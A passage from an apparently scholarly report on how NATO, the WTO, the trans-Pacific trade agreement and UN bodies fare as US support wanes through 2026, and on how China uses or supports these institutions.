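Because Article 5 lets each government decide how to respond to an attack, the American troops stationed in Europe are better evidence of the American commitment than a summit declaration. In October 2025 the United States brought a brigade home from Europe without replacing it. American officials said the withdrawal did not signal a weaker commitment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. draws down troops on NATO's eastern flank as Europe frets* (2025). Task & Purpose's *101st Airborne infantry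 unit leaves Europe as US focuses on border* reports that the Republican chairmen of both congressional armed services committees objected.

In May 2026 Trump announced a cut of 5,000 troops without coordinating with the allies. He was angry at Germany, whose chancellor had criticised the American war with Iran. But most of the cut fell on Poland, which lost a planned deployment of about 4,000 soldiers. WSOC-TV's *NATO's top officer doesn't expect more American drawdowns beyond the 5,000 troops* (2026) reports that the size of the cut alarmed the allies less than the lack of coordination and the impression that Washington was punishing Germany.

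Only Poland and the Baltic states had reached the 5% spending target by the Ankara summit. Until recently, they had believed this would secure lasting American support, according to The Straits Times' *Quiet US pullback in Eastern Europe sparks wider allied worries* (2026). But higher spending had not brought them a reliable commitment, since the United States had quietly withdrawn several hundred soldiers from Estonia.

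By 30 September the United States had about 78,000 military personnel in Europe, down from about 90,000 two years earlier. A Pentagon review that began in the summer led allies to fear further cuts of up to 25,000. In mid-November The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (2026) reported that the allies now expected cuts of about 5,000, with reductions mainly in Germany and reinforcements for countries near Russia. Officials attributed the change to higher European spending, but the Pentagon had also realised how heavily its war with Iran relied on bases in Europe. This reliance gives the allies some leverage, because the United States would lose bases it needs if it left.

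The review was due on 1 December, but American diplomats told the allies that Washington would not present it until 2027. According to Gândul's *SUA amână prezentarea raportului privind reorganizarea prezenței militare americane din Europa*, the delay came after three Russian missiles exploded in Poland and during a new American effort to negotiate peace in Ukraine. At the end of 2026, the allies had a reaffirmed treaty but no settled American plan for the forces that support it.

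Congress has done more than the treaty to limit the president's choices. A law of December 2023 forbids him to withdraw the United States from NATO without the consent of two thirds of the senators present or a new act of Congress. The law might not hold up in court, since the Constitution does not specify who can end a treaty. When President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court declined to rule on whether he had the power to do so.

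Under a second law, from 2025, the Pentagon must assess the risks, consult the allies and wait 60 days after reporting to Congress before it can keep fewer than 76,000 troops in Europe for more than 45 days. A further cut of 5,000 from the September level would leave about 73,000 and trigger these conditions, although El Cronista notes that it is unclear whether the expected cut would be in addition to the one announced in May.

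These laws support Ikenberry's view that divided power makes a democracy's commitments harder to reverse. But they protect American membership much better than they protect the alliance's function. Congress can stop a president from leaving the treaty or make him delay a troop cut, but it can't easily make him send those troops to fight.

### What Europe could replace

Running NATO's organisation without the United States would be fairly cheap. Its common budgets come to about €5 billion a year, of which the United States pays roughly 15%. Replacing American forces would cost far more, and the alliance itself created some of the gaps that Europe would have to fill. Wallander observes that European members chose not to build large navies or transport fleets because they knew the United States would supply them. NATO has therefore limited the weaker states' ability to act alone far more than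 that of its founder.

General Alexus Grynkewich, the American who commands NATO's forces in Europe, expects his country to withdraw more troops over several years and supply only what the allies can't yet provide. B1TV's *NATO confirmă reducerea trupelor americane din Europa* lists nuclear protection, satellite intelligence and strategic support among the capabilities the United States would keep supplying. B1TV also cites reports that Washington was considering cutting the forces it would send to NATO in a major crisis.

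The main gaps in late 2026 were these:

- **Nuclear deterrence.** Britain and France have nuclear weapons and agreed in July 2025 that they could coordinate their use, but their arsenals are small beside the American or Russian ones.
- **Intelligence and early warning.** European governments have some military satellites but depend on the United States for much of what they need to detect missile launches and find distant targets.
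- **Air and missile defence.** European countries are buying more systems, many of them American, and Ukraine needs the same interceptors.
- **Long-range missiles.** About a dozen countries have formed a group to develop them, which will take years.
- **Transport and refuelling in the air.** Europe has aircraft for both, but too few to move and sustain a large force without American help.

European governments had begun to prepare for a smaller American role. At Ankara the European allies and Canada made a joint commitment (Office of the President of Finland, 2026) separate from the declaration they signed with the United States. Nine countries, led by Canada, are setting up a defence bank. NATO plans to spend €27 billion on fuel storage and pipelines, some of them reaching its eastern members (NATO, 2026).

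The allies now doubt American intentions while the institutions remain in place, which is close to the test that Ikenberry's dispute with Randall Schweller called for. Their alarm suggests that trust in the United States had reassured them more than the institutions had. Yet they are making most of their new arrangements within NATO, as we would expect from Keohane's argument that new regimes are hard to build. The threat from Russia also gives them a reason to stay, so their behaviour doesn't show that they would keep the alliance if they felt safe.

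European allies also have no other headquarters that could run a large war. The European Union has a small military planning staff, but SHAPE, NATO's military headquarters, has the commanders, the communications and the experience from years of joint exercises. An American general still leads it.

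## Trade rules without American support

Maintaining trade rules without the United States should be easier than defending Europe without it, because the rules require lawyers and a small secretariat rather than an army. The United States disabled the trade regime's appeals tribunal in 2019 and broke the regime's basic tariff rules in 2025, but it remains a member and the world's largest importer. The regime therefore shows what other members do when a founder withdraws its support but keeps its power.

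### From the GATT to binding rulings

Twenty-three governments signed the GATT in 1947. Each promised to keep its tariffs below agreed ceilings and to charge all members the same tariff on a given product. This equal treatment, called most-favoured-nation (MFN), has exceptions, mainly for free-trade agreements. A panel of experts could rule on a complaint that a member had broken the rules, but the ruling took effect only by consensus, so the loser could block it.

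*Institutional innovation in response to backlash* (Pelc, 2024) describes how American negotiators got that veto removed in the talks that created the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995. WTO members adopt a panel's ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. If the loser doesn't comply, the winner can get permission to retaliate with tariffs. Canada, Japan and the European Union (EU) worried about being stuck with badly reasoned rulings, so they asked for an appeals stage. The United States accepted the new Appellate Body on the understanding that members would use it only in extraordinary cases, but governments were soon appealing most of the cases they lost.

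In Pelc's account, the United States wanted binding rulings, presumably with other countries' trade barriers in mind, but had never much wanted the tribunal it got. This makes the result look more accidental than scholars often suggest when they treat it, as in Ikenberry's theory, as a hegemon deliberately limiting its own power.

### Why Washington turned against the Appellate Body

Many of the most bitter disputes concerned dumping, which means selling abroad for less than at home. Suppose a foreign firm charges $100 at home and sells one unit in the United States for $90 and another for $110. On average it isn't dumping. But American officials used a method called zeroing, which counted the $10 shortfall on the first sale and ignored the $10 excess on the second. This gave a dumping margin of $5 a unit. The WTO's Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against zeroing. American officials replied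 that no WTO agreement forbade the method and that the tribunal was inventing obligations.

The WTO's dispute rules forbid rulings that add to members' obligations. In February 2020 the US trade representative's office (USTR) published 174 pages of complaints that the Appellate Body had issued such rulings and had missed its deadlines. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) presents this limit on rulings as a matter of sovereignty, because it protects the United States from rules that Congress has not approved.

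Some of this criticism was fair, and the governments that later created a substitute for the Appellate Body gave it stricter time limits and a narrower mandate. But the United States also had more to lose from enforcement than most members. In Pelc's data for 2019, it imposed more measures that harmed others' trade than any other country did, though not all of them broke WTO rules.

The Appellate Body had seven seats with four-year terms, which WTO members filled by consensus. The Obama administration blocked the reappointment of a South Korean member in 2016, and the Trump administration then refused to agree to any appointments. An appeal needs three judges, and only one remained after two finished their terms on 10 December 2019. The Biden administration did not lift the blockade. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026)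 reports that on 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies, and that the United States again refused.

### Appeals into the void

A government that loses before a panel can still appeal, but nobody can hear the appeal. The other members cannot adopt the ruling until the appeal is over, so it never becomes binding and the winner never gets permission to retaliate. In practice, losing governments have regained the veto they had under the GATT. In Keohane's terms, a cheat can now put off punishment indefinitely.

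The United States has itself appealed to the Appellate Body while keeping it non-functional. On 30 January 2026, a panel upheld China's complaint about American tax credits that paid more for projects with domestic content. Naidu (2026) explains in *Into the Void* that the panel found breaches of three WTO agreements. The United States appealed on 24 February. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the United States blocked new appointments for the 95th time on the same day.

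Other members have behaved similarly. They could have agreed to let panel rulings stand, but losers have generally appealed instead, according to IISD's *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis*. Pelc counted 18 such appeals, eight of them by the United States. The EU made one in August 2020, after losing to Russia. In September 2026 the WTO's legal director put the total at 25, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026).

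Governments still bring cases, but far fewer than before. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reports 55 since the paralysis began, or about eight a year. The WTO numbers its disputes in order, and one from 2026 is number 646, which implies about 590 in the first 25 years, or nearly 24 a year. These figures don't support the British government's claim, quoted in *The UK Joins the MPIA* (2025), that the system is "busier than ever". A panel ruling can still help the two sides settle. China and Türkiye, for example, asked the other members to put off adopting a July 2026 ruling on electric vehicles while they negotiated.

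### The interim appeal arrangement

In 2020 the EU and 15 other WTO members, including China, Brazil and Canada, set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). It relies on a little-used article of the organization's dispute rules that lets two members settle a dispute by arbitration. Participants promise to use arbitration for appeals in disputes with one another. Three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten hear each appeal, and their award is binding without a vote of the whole membership, so the United States can't block it.

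Japan joined the arbitration arrangement in 2023 and Britain in 2025. Cambodia's entry in September 2026 brought it to 62 WTO members and 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*. The count of 62 includes both the EU and each of its 27 states. The trade figure probably overstates the arrangement's reach too, because it applies only when both sides are members. If 60.4% is the members' share of all trade, and they trade with outsiders as readily as with one another, only about 36% of world trade is between members.

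The arrangement had produced two awards by July 2025. The first, in December 2022, mostly upheld a ruling against Colombian duties on frozen chips from Europe. The second found for the EU in a dispute over Chinese court orders that stopped patent holders from suing abroad. This is a small caseload, but an appeals stage can also work by making governments settle or accept a panel's ruling. By 2023, 11 disputes between participants had reached a panel, and in all of them both sides had confirmed that they would follow the new procedure.

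Pelc looked for a wider effect in records of trade measures from 2008 to 2022. On average, a country imposed 1.3 harmful measures a year on a given partner. When both belonged to the MPIA, the figure was 0.6 to 0.9 lower, and the gap grew from 2020 to 2022. Pelc's explanation is deterrence, which is plausible. But the comparison doesn't control for every lasting difference between pairs of countries, so the governments that chose to join may already have been treating one another better.

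The WTO's Appellate Body can no longer hear cases, so a country that loses a dispute can block the ruling by appealing it. To avoid relying on goodwill alone, the EU gave itself the power in 2021 to retaliate against outsiders that do this to rulings in its favour, without waiting for WTO permission. Pelc thinks such retaliation would break WTO rules, which would mean that the regime's main defender was prepared to break one of its rules to protect the others.

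### The Trans-Pacific agreement without the United States

Twelve countries signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership in February 2016. Four small economies had started the project, but the United States had led the negotiations and its market was the main attraction. President Trump withdrew the United States in January 2017. The agreement could not take effect without it, because ratification was required from countries with 85% of the group's combined output, and the United States alone had about 60%.

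Led by Japan, the other eleven removed this obstacle and signed a revised agreement in March 2018. It took effect that December, after six had ratified it. They suspended 22 provisions, half of them on intellectual property, including longer copyright terms, patent extensions to make up for delays, and eight years' protection for the test data behind a class of advanced medicines. The members also narrowed foreign investors' right to sue governments. The United States had pressed most of the suspended provisions on reluctant partners. The members kept the tariff cuts and most of the other rules, and could restore the suspended provisions by agreement if the United States returned.

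The eleven remaining countries took little more than a year to reach their agreement, compared with more than five for the original Trans-Pacific Partnership. This supports Keohane's view that governments can keep rules they could hardly have negotiated from scratch, although these governments inherited only a text, not a working organisation. The United States also did little to stop them.

Britain became the first new member of the CPTPP, the trans-Pacific trade agreement, in December 2024. Other applicants include China, Taiwan, Costa Rica and Indonesia, and every existing member has to approve each one.

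Being outside the agreement hurt American exporters. In 2019 Japan charged a 38.5% tariff on American beef but 26.6% on beef from members such as Australia. Washington responded by negotiating a separate deal in which Japan gave American farmers most of what they had lost. The United States wanted the access that members had, but it was strong enough to get most of it without accepting the agreement's other rules.

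### The tariffs of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 President Trump announced a tariff of 10% on most imports and higher rates for dozens of countries. The tariffs broke both of the GATT's original promises, because many exceeded the ceilings the United States had agreed to and the rates differed from one country to another. American judges restrained him more than the WTO did. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the emergency law he had relied on did not authorise tariffs, and the administration turned to other laws. It has since used one of them to impose additional duties of 25% and 12.5% on Brazilian goods.

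Brazil asked the WTO for a dispute panel in November 2026. The United States objected, but it can do so only once, so Brazil can get the panel by asking again. If Brazil wins, the United States can block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

Few governments retaliated. China and Canada did, while the EU prepared to but in July 2025 accepted a 15% tariff on most of its exports. It also promised to abolish its own industrial tariffs for American goods alone, which is hard to reconcile with equal treatment. In February 2026 Indonesia promised to change import licensing rules that a WTO panel had condemned years earlier. That may be a gain for open trade, but the United States got it through bilateral pressure.

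The other WTO members have mostly kept to equal treatment among themselves. The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, says that 72% of world goods trade still takes place on MFN terms (Addeh 2026, *Okonjo-Iweala*). The figure was about 80% before the tariffs. The United States takes roughly 13% of the world's goods imports, so its departure from those terms could account for the whole fall. If other governments had copied it on any scale, the share would probably be much lower. The remaining 28% includes trade under free-trade agreements, which WTO rules allow.

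Growth in trade is weaker evidence. Goods trade grew by 4.6% in 2025, when the WTO had expected about 2.5%, but semiconductors and other goods for artificial intelligence accounted for 42% of the growth, and all other goods contributed only about 2.7 percentage points. The MFN figure also leaves out non-tariff rules. The Straits Times' *World order has irrevocably changed, says WTO chief* reports that 102 of the 166 members had not filed their subsidy notifications for 2025.

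### No agreement in Yaoundé

Trade ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from 26 to 30 March 2026. They adopted two minor decisions, on small economies and on help for developing countries with product standards, but could not agree on a declaration or a plan for reforming the WTO. They also let lapse a 28-year-old ban on customs duties on downloads, streaming and other electronic transmissions.

The United States was defending a rule when it supported the ban on electronic duties. It wanted a permanent ban, or at least a long extension, while Brazil would accept only about two years, according to Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026). American hostility therefore explains only part of the WTO's trouble in making rules. The organisation decides by consensus, and other members use their vetoes too. In 2024 India, among others, kept an investment agreement with more than 120 supporters out of the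 WTO's rulebook. By May 2026, 60 members had agreed to ban electronic duties among themselves.

### What the other members cannot replace

The organisation itself is in little danger. *DDG Nordquist* pointed out in June 2026 that no member has ever left and that more than 20 governments are negotiating to join. The tariff rules still govern most trade outside the United States, so the other members have preserved much of the regime's function. Enforcement is now patchy, and members rarely agree on new rules that apply to all of them.

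Neither substitute can make the United States keep its promises. India, South Korea and Indonesia were also outside the MPIA in September 2026, so they too could block panel rulings by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body. The Trans-Pacific members can write new rules, but only for themselves, and no agreement among them can replace access to the American market. The most direct repair would be to make panel rulings final, an option WTO members discussed in October 2026, but the United States could block that as well.

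Pelc concludes that institutions may survive even "hegemonic sabotage". His data end in 2022, and until then the United States had done little more than complain about the MPIA. It objected to paying the arbitrators from the WTO's budget, for example, but did not use its full power to stop the payments. The EU's members contribute nearly three times as much to that budget as the United States does, so Snidal's small group could afford to pay for the tribunal.

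The outcome was different when taking part could bring American punishment. After the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, European governments created a payment channel for trade with Iran that avoided the dollar. It failed, largely because European banks feared provoking the United States. No MPIA member has yet had to choose between the arrangement and its access to the American market.

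## China and the post-1945 institutions

Whether the post-1945 institutions outlast American dominance depends more on China than on any other member. No other state has gained as much on the United States, and none could do as much to build a different order. Scholars disagree about what China wants from the existing one, partly because the same behaviour can be read as support for the institutions or as waiting until China is strong enough to change them.

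### Predictions about a rising China

In *The Rise of China and the Future of the West* (2008), John Ikenberry argued that the Western order was hard to overturn and easy to join. A rising state could get rich through its open markets and gain influence in its institutions. Nuclear weapons had also made war between great powers, the usual way of replacing an order, far too dangerous. Ten years later, Ikenberry conceded that China was trying to build rival regional institutions but saw "stubborn limits" on what it could do.

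John Mearsheimer expects a powerful China to seek dominance in Asia, much as the United States did in the Americas. *Bound to Fail* (Mearsheimer 2019) predicts one order to manage the world economy and two smaller ones, one led by China and the other by the United States, for the security competition between them. On this view China could stay in the WTO and the IMF for decades while building an order of its own, so its membership alone doesn't prove him wrong.

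Rush Doshi, an American scholar who later worked in the Biden White House, sees China's membership in the post-1945 institutions as part of a plan. In *The Long Game* (2021), he used Communist Party texts to argue that China began trying to blunt American power after 1989, started building its own influence in Asia after the 2008 financial crisis, and extended this effort worldwide from about 2016. China wanted to join the WTO, for example, partly because membership would end the yearly debate in Congress over tariffs on Chinese goods. Ikenberry would cite China's entry into the WTO as evidence that the order attracts newcomers.

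The Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston has been the main critic of the claim that China wants to overturn the international order. In *Is China a Status Quo Power?* (2003), he used several indicators to show that China's foreign policy was in some cases more supportive of the status quo than sceptics believed. In *China in a World of Orders* (2019), he rejected the choice between "status quo" and "revisionist". He treated trade, human rights, the environment and other fields as separate orders, and found that China supports some, opposes others and partly supports the rest.

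Johnston (2019), in *The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China*, applies this to the common complaint that American engagement with China had failed. In 1997 President Clinton said that engagement would draw China into security partnerships, open trade, arms control, coalitions against terrorism and crime, environmental protection and human rights. Johnston concludes that China's support had probably grown in every one of these areas except human rights. He concedes that these judgements are relative, and China started from a low base. Clinton's list also left out the law of the sea, where Johnston calls China "an obvious outlier".

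The political scientist Stacie Goddard asks how a dissatisfied state's ties to an order affect the way it will challenge that order. In *Embedded Revisionism* (2018), she measures a state's position by its access, or how closely it is tied to the main institutions, and its brokerage, or how far it connects groups of states that otherwise have few ties to one another.

| Position | Access | Brokerage | Likely strategy | Historical example |
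|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | High | Low | Seek changes through the institutions | Russia in the 1820s |
| Bridging | High | High | Use the rules to transform the order | Prussia in the 1860s |
| Isolated | Low | High | Leave and build a separate system | Soviet Union in the early Cold War |
| Rogue | Low | Low | Use force | Japan in the 1930s |

Goddard (*The Outsiders*, 2022) thinks China is in a bridging position because it belongs to the main institutions and has built others outside them. In her account, Russia has too few ties inside or outside those institutions and so resorts to violence. She disagrees with Ikenberry on an important point, because she thinks membership gives a challenger allies, legitimacy and leverage over its trading partners. But a bridging state looks like an ordinary reformer at first, so its critics and defenders can both cite the early evidence. Prussia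 is also an awkward example of a revolution through rules, because it fought three wars between 1864 and 1871.

Jessica Chen Weiss and Jeremy Wallace argue in *Domestic Politics, China's Rise, and the Future of the Liberal International Order* (2021) that the Communist Party's way of ruling conflicts with many liberal principles but could coexist with an order based on sovereignty and state-managed markets. They expect China to be least flexible on issues central to the Party's survival, such as territory. On less central issues, ministries, provinces and firms may want different things, which leaves more room for compromise but can also make promises hard to carry out. They add that China's success within the system has weakened American support for it. If so, the order Ikenberry describes was open enough to attract China but lost some American support as a result.

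### The UN seat, the dues and the peacekeepers

The Republic of China held China's permanent Security Council seat from 1945 and kept it after losing the mainland to the Communists in 1949. Chinese accounts of the international order commonly include this episode (Carnegie Endowment, 2019). In October 1971 the General Assembly voted 76 to 35 to give the seat to Beijing.

China has since become a full participant in the UN in nearly every respect. It paid about 1% of the regular budget in 2000 and owes 20% for 2025–27, just below the United States' 22%. Dues depend mainly on national income, so they have followed the shift in economic power much faster than IMF quotas have. China gets no extra votes for the money, but it already has a veto in the Security Council and does not want Japan to gain one.

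China doesn't always pay its UN contributions promptly. Its contribution for 2024 arrived in the last days of December, too late for the UN to make much use of it that year. China still paid in full, while American arrears caused most of the UN's cash shortage.

China moved from rejecting UN peacekeeping to supporting it. For its first ten years in the UN, it refused to vote on peacekeeping missions or pay for them. It sent its first military observers in 1990 and its first infantry battalion, to South Sudan, around the start of 2015. For most of the past decade it has supplied more peacekeepers than the other four permanent members combined, and it is now responsible for about 24% of the peacekeeping budget.

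China has sometimes used its veto over UN peacekeeping missions to punish governments that deal with Taiwan. In January 1997 it blocked observers for Guatemala's peace agreement, then allowed them ten days later, after Guatemala softened its position on Taiwan. In 1999 it ended a mission in Macedonia soon after that country had recognised Taiwan, though it officially argued that the mission had finished its work.

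### What General Assembly votes measure

Scholars often use votes in the General Assembly to estimate how close governments are to one another. The simplest measure is how often two states vote the same way. Suppose China and the United States agree on six resolutions in one year and disagree on four about the Middle East, which gives an agreement score of 60%. If the next year brings the same six agreements but eight Middle East votes, their score falls to 43%, although neither has changed its position.

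Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten proposed a better measure in 2017. They placed each state on a line according to its voting record and estimated where on that line each resolution divided the members. In simplified form, the probability that a state votes for a resolution the United States favours is

Φ(b(x − c))

where x is the state's position, c is the dividing point, b is how sharply the resolution divides the members, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the standard normal curve. If b is 1 and the state is one unit on the American side of the dividing point, it votes yes 84% of the time. At the dividing point it does so 50% of the time. The Assembly passes some resolutions year after year in nearly the same words, so the model can hold c constant for those and treat a changed vote as a change in the state's position.

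China's position, as estimated from UN votes, has long been far from the American one and close to those of most developing countries. Its distance from the United States is weak evidence of how much it supports the UN, because the United States is itself often in a small minority there. The estimates also leave out most resolutions, which pass without a vote.

China has reason to like the UN General Assembly, where it usually sides with the majority. *China's Middle-Power Practices with Great-Power Outcomes*, published by the American research institute NBR, finds that China is pushing for debates and decisions to take place in the Assembly and not only in the Security Council. This reform works within the UN's own rules, and China gives up little by it, because Assembly resolutions on such questions don't bind states and China keeps its veto in the Council.

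### Trade: joined, with large exceptions

China joined the WTO in December 2001, after 15 years of negotiations and on stricter terms than most members had accepted. For 12 years, for example, other members could restrict surges of imports from China more easily than surges from elsewhere. China's average tariff fell from around 40% in the early 1990s to between 7% and 8% now.

The evidence on other barriers is mixed. Johnston cites OECD indicators of how easily goods cross borders. China improved in five of eleven areas between 2015 and 2017 and got worse in two. In services, its barriers rose in ten of 22 sectors between 2014 and 2018 and fell in eight, although the overall index of services barriers declined slightly. Johnston also lists weak protection of intellectual property, technology theft and opaque regulation, but calls China moderately supportive of the trade order.

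Other WTO members have filed roughly fifty cases against China, which has filed about thirty of its own. When China loses, it usually changes the disputed measure, though often narrowly or late. After a 2014 ruling against its export limits on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, it abolished its quotas and export duties. In 2025 it imposed new licensing controls on exports of some of the same materials, citing security. The ruling changed Chinese policy for about ten years, but it didn't stop China from using the materials as leverage once its dispute with the United States became serious enough.

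China also uses the weaknesses of the dispute system. It belongs to the interim appeal arrangement, but in 2023, after losing a case to the United States, which is not a member, it appealed to the defunct Appellate Body. In April 2025 it filed complaints against the new American tariffs and imposed its own in retaliation without waiting for a ruling. When it wants to punish a smaller country, it sometimes avoids formal measures, which makes a legal complaint difficult. For example, Lithuanian goods could no longer clear Chinese customs in 2021 after Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under its own name.

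In September 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced that China would not seek new special and differential treatment in present or future WTO negotiations. Such provisions give developing countries longer deadlines or lighter obligations, and the United States had long complained that China claimed them. China kept its status as a developing country and the benefits it already had. The concession removes an obstacle to new agreements, but China gives up nothing until members conclude one. They made little progress when they met in Yaoundé six months later.

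### Human rights: changing the work from inside

China signed the main treaty on civil and political rights in 1998 but has never ratified it. It ratified the companion treaty on economic and social rights in 2001. It has held a seat on the UN Human Rights Council for most of the council's existence and, like every UN member, undergoes regular reviews of its human rights record.

China opposes any procedure that singles out a country without that country's consent. In August 2022 the UN human rights office reported that China's treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity. In October, Western governments asked the UN Human Rights Council only to debate the report and lost by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions.

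China also tries to change the general principles of the UN's human rights work. In 2018 the Human Rights Council adopted China's resolution on "mutually beneficial cooperation" by 28 votes to 1, with the United States opposed and 17 abstentions. The resolution emphasised dialogue between governments and contained little about governments' accountability to the people whose rights they violate. In the UN's budget committee, China has tried to cut posts for human rights staff on peacekeeping missions.

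China's approach is reform in a procedural sense, since China wins votes and amends texts. These changes could still end the regime in Stephen Krasner's sense if they removed the norm that outsiders may judge how a government treats its own people. Johnston describes the method as using "the norms of one extant order to oppose the norms of another", with sovereignty as the norm China invokes most.

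### The South China Sea: a ruling refused

The Philippines brought a case against China in 2013 under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which China had ratified in 1996. China claimed historic rights inside a line that encloses most of the South China Sea. In July 2016 an arbitral tribunal found that these rights had no legal basis where they exceeded what the convention allows. China refused to take part in the case and called the ruling null and void.

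The award was binding on both China and the Philippines, so China's rejection of it clearly challenged a rule China had accepted. Later in 2016, China let Filipino fishermen return to the waters around Scarborough Shoal, as the ruling required, but treated this as a concession to a friendlier Philippine president. Since 2023, China's coast guard has used water cannon against Philippine ships in the area, and in September 2025 China declared a nature reserve at the shoal.

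The United States also rejected the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment on its support for rebels in Nicaragua, and it has never ratified the Law of the Sea convention. Goddard thinks it should ratify the convention, because doing so would give its objections to Chinese conduct more legitimacy. The American record makes China's refusal less unusual for a great power, but the refusal is still noncompliance.

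### Lending and debt

China has belonged to the World Bank since 1980, first mainly as a borrower and later also as a donor. China's state banks lend far more than the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) does, often for projects in the Belt and Road Initiative, the infrastructure programme China launched in 2013.

These loans created a problem for the rules on debt relief. When a country can't repay its debts, the Paris Club, a group of mostly Western creditor governments, shares information about what each member is owed and gives relief on comparable terms. China is the largest government lender to developing countries but is not a member. *How China Lends* (Gelpern et al., 2021) examined 100 Chinese loan contracts and found that nearly three quarters required the borrower to keep the debt out of restructuring by the Paris Club or similar groups. Many also had confidentiality clauses,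 so other creditors could not easily find out what a borrower owed. These clauses restrict the information that creditors need to cooperate, according to Keohane's explanation.

China has since moved partly back toward the Paris Club's approach. In 2020 it joined other G20 governments in the Common Framework, which applies the club's methods to a wider group of lenders. Zambia, which defaulted that November, reached an agreement with its official creditors in June 2023 on $6.3 billion of debt, about two thirds of it owed to China. China accepted longer repayment periods and lower interest but resisted reducing the principal.

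| Issue | China's record | What full compliance would cost it |
|---|---|---|
| UN membership and dues | Joined | Money |
| Peacekeeping | Joined, after refusing until 1981 | Money and some casualties |
| General Assembly | Joined, and seeks a larger role for it | Very little |
| Trade | Joined, but challenges limits on subsidies and coercion | Control over industry and a means of pressure |
| Human rights | Reforms the procedures and challenges outside scrutiny | Some of the Party's control at home |
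| South China Sea | Challenged | Maritime claims the Party has promised to defend |
| Development lending | Joined the World Bank, challenged the debt rules, now partly accepts them | Losses on loans and some influence over borrowers |

China complies most readily when it gives up little by doing so, which supports Weiss and Wallace's explanation. The pattern fits Doshi's argument less well, because a state following one plan to displace the order would have little reason to pay a fifth of the UN budget or abolish export quotas after a ruling. Doshi could answer that a patient challenger accepts small losses.

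### The Global Governance Initiative and the American withdrawals

Xi Jinping announced the Global Governance Initiative on 1 September 2025, at a meeting of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation in Tianjin. It has five principles: sovereign equality, respect for international law, multilateralism, putting people first, and practical results. China had already launched initiatives on development, security and civilisation, and that July it had proposed a new organisation on artificial intelligence.

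The initiative presents China as the UN's defender. Its concept paper argues that developing countries have too little say, that states ignore the UN's authority and that global institutions achieve too little. It doesn't propose replacing the UN or rewriting the Charter. It also doesn't offer to limit the veto, although giving permanent members a veto fits poorly with sovereign equality.

The American withdrawals from dozens of UN and other bodies gave China an opportunity to back this defence with money. In May 2025 it promised the World Health Organization $500 million over five years, or $100 million a year, compared with the roughly $640 million a year that the United States contributed in 2022–23. China has also replaced little of the American money for humanitarian aid. It seems willing to pay its assessed share and to gain influence as the United States leaves, but unwilling to carry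 the costs that Charles Kindleberger thought a stabilising power had to bear.

### Whether China is changing what the institutions stand for

Critics often say that China protects the UN as an organisation while emptying it of liberal content. The human rights record supports this, as does China's treatment of the 1971 resolution that gave it the UN seat. The resolution does not mention Taiwan's status, but China says it confirms that Taiwan is part of China and uses it to keep Taiwan out of UN meetings. Taiwan attended the World Health Assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, when its government was on better terms with Beijing, and has been excluded since.

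The criticism assumes that the institutions stood for liberal principles from the start. Johnston points out that sovereignty and territorial integrity are older than liberalism and that the UN is built on them. The Charter commits the UN both to promote human rights and to stay out of matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction, and later practice gave human rights more weight. China wants to reverse that emphasis, and many governments agree.

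China's support for sovereignty is also selective. When the General Assembly condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine in March 2022, by 141 votes to 5, China abstained. It abstained again in February 2025 on a European-backed resolution reaffirming Ukraine's territorial integrity, which the United States voted against. Territorial integrity is the norm China invokes most firmly over Taiwan, and Johnston places it in the order China supports most strongly. Yet China would not defend it when that meant criticising an important partner. This is better evidence that China uses norms when they suit it than its human rights record is, because China has never claimed to accept the human rights norm in dispute.

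### How to tell support from use

Paying dues, voting with the majority and bringing trade complaints are compatible with either interpretation, because they also serve Chinese interests. China's abolition of rare earth quotas is somewhat better evidence of support, although China had other ways to help its manufacturers. If China lost a case over its subsidies to state-owned firms, accepted the award under the interim arrangement and cut the subsidies, that would be much stronger evidence. Applying a rule against a friend would also be strong evidence, as a vote against Russia over Ukraine would have been.

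Changes in China's behavior over time could help distinguish the theories. If Doshi is right, China should become less compliant in trade and finance as it grows stronger, and not only on issues that touch the Party's hold on power. If Weiss and Wallace are right, it should keep making concessions where its domestic interests are divided and the Party's survival isn't at stake, however strong it becomes. China's rare earth controls of 2025 fit Doshi's prediction, although it adopted them during a trade war that the United States had started. Its more flexible position on debt fits Weiss and Wallace's.

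The departure of the United States from the Human Rights Council and other bodies offers another test. While the United States was a member, China could present its resistance to country investigations as a defence against American pressure. If China keeps cutting the staff and powers of those investigations after its main rival has left, that pressure was probably not the reason for its resistance.

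## Intelsat: a regime founded on a lead in satellites

Unlike the institutions of the 1940s, Intelsat can show what happens when a founder loses its lead altogether, because the American lead in communications satellites was narrower and much shorter. In the early 1960s the United States was the only country with working communications satellites, and it used that advantage to found Intelsat, an international organisation that owned and ran a global satellite system. Within about twenty years, Europeans could build and launch their own.

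### A company with orders to cooperate

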